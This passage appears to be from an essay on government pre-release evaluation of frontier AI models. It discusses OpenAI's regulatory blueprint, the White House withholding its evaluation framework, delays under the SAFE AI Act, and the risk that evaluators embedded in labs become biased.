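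Governments have some expertise that labs lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that federal agencies are uniquely placed to judge some dangers because they have classified intelligence and specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But OpenAI has an interest in how Congress designs its regulator. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published the blueprint in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Even if a lab can't choose its evaluator, it may still influence the rules that the evaluator applies.

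The public might not find out if those rules became too lenient. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, and that only selected companies would see it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test for biological weapons might help someone build one. But independent critics couldn't object to a standard they hadn't seen, and the companies under evaluation, which would know the standard, might want it weaker.

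Delay is a problem for both supporters and opponents of government evaluation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have begun in mid-2028. Each week of evaluation would then delay a product that might be safe and useful. Reviewing a model after release avoids that delay, but METR published its critique of the February risk report in May, when people had already been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

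Embedding evaluators in companies during training could reduce the delay, since they would already know a model well when the company wanted to release it. But they would also share an office with the people they were judging, perhaps for years. In the bargaining experiments, identifying with one side was enough to bias people who had nothing to gain. Moving evaluators between companies would limit this bias, but with each move the government would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.
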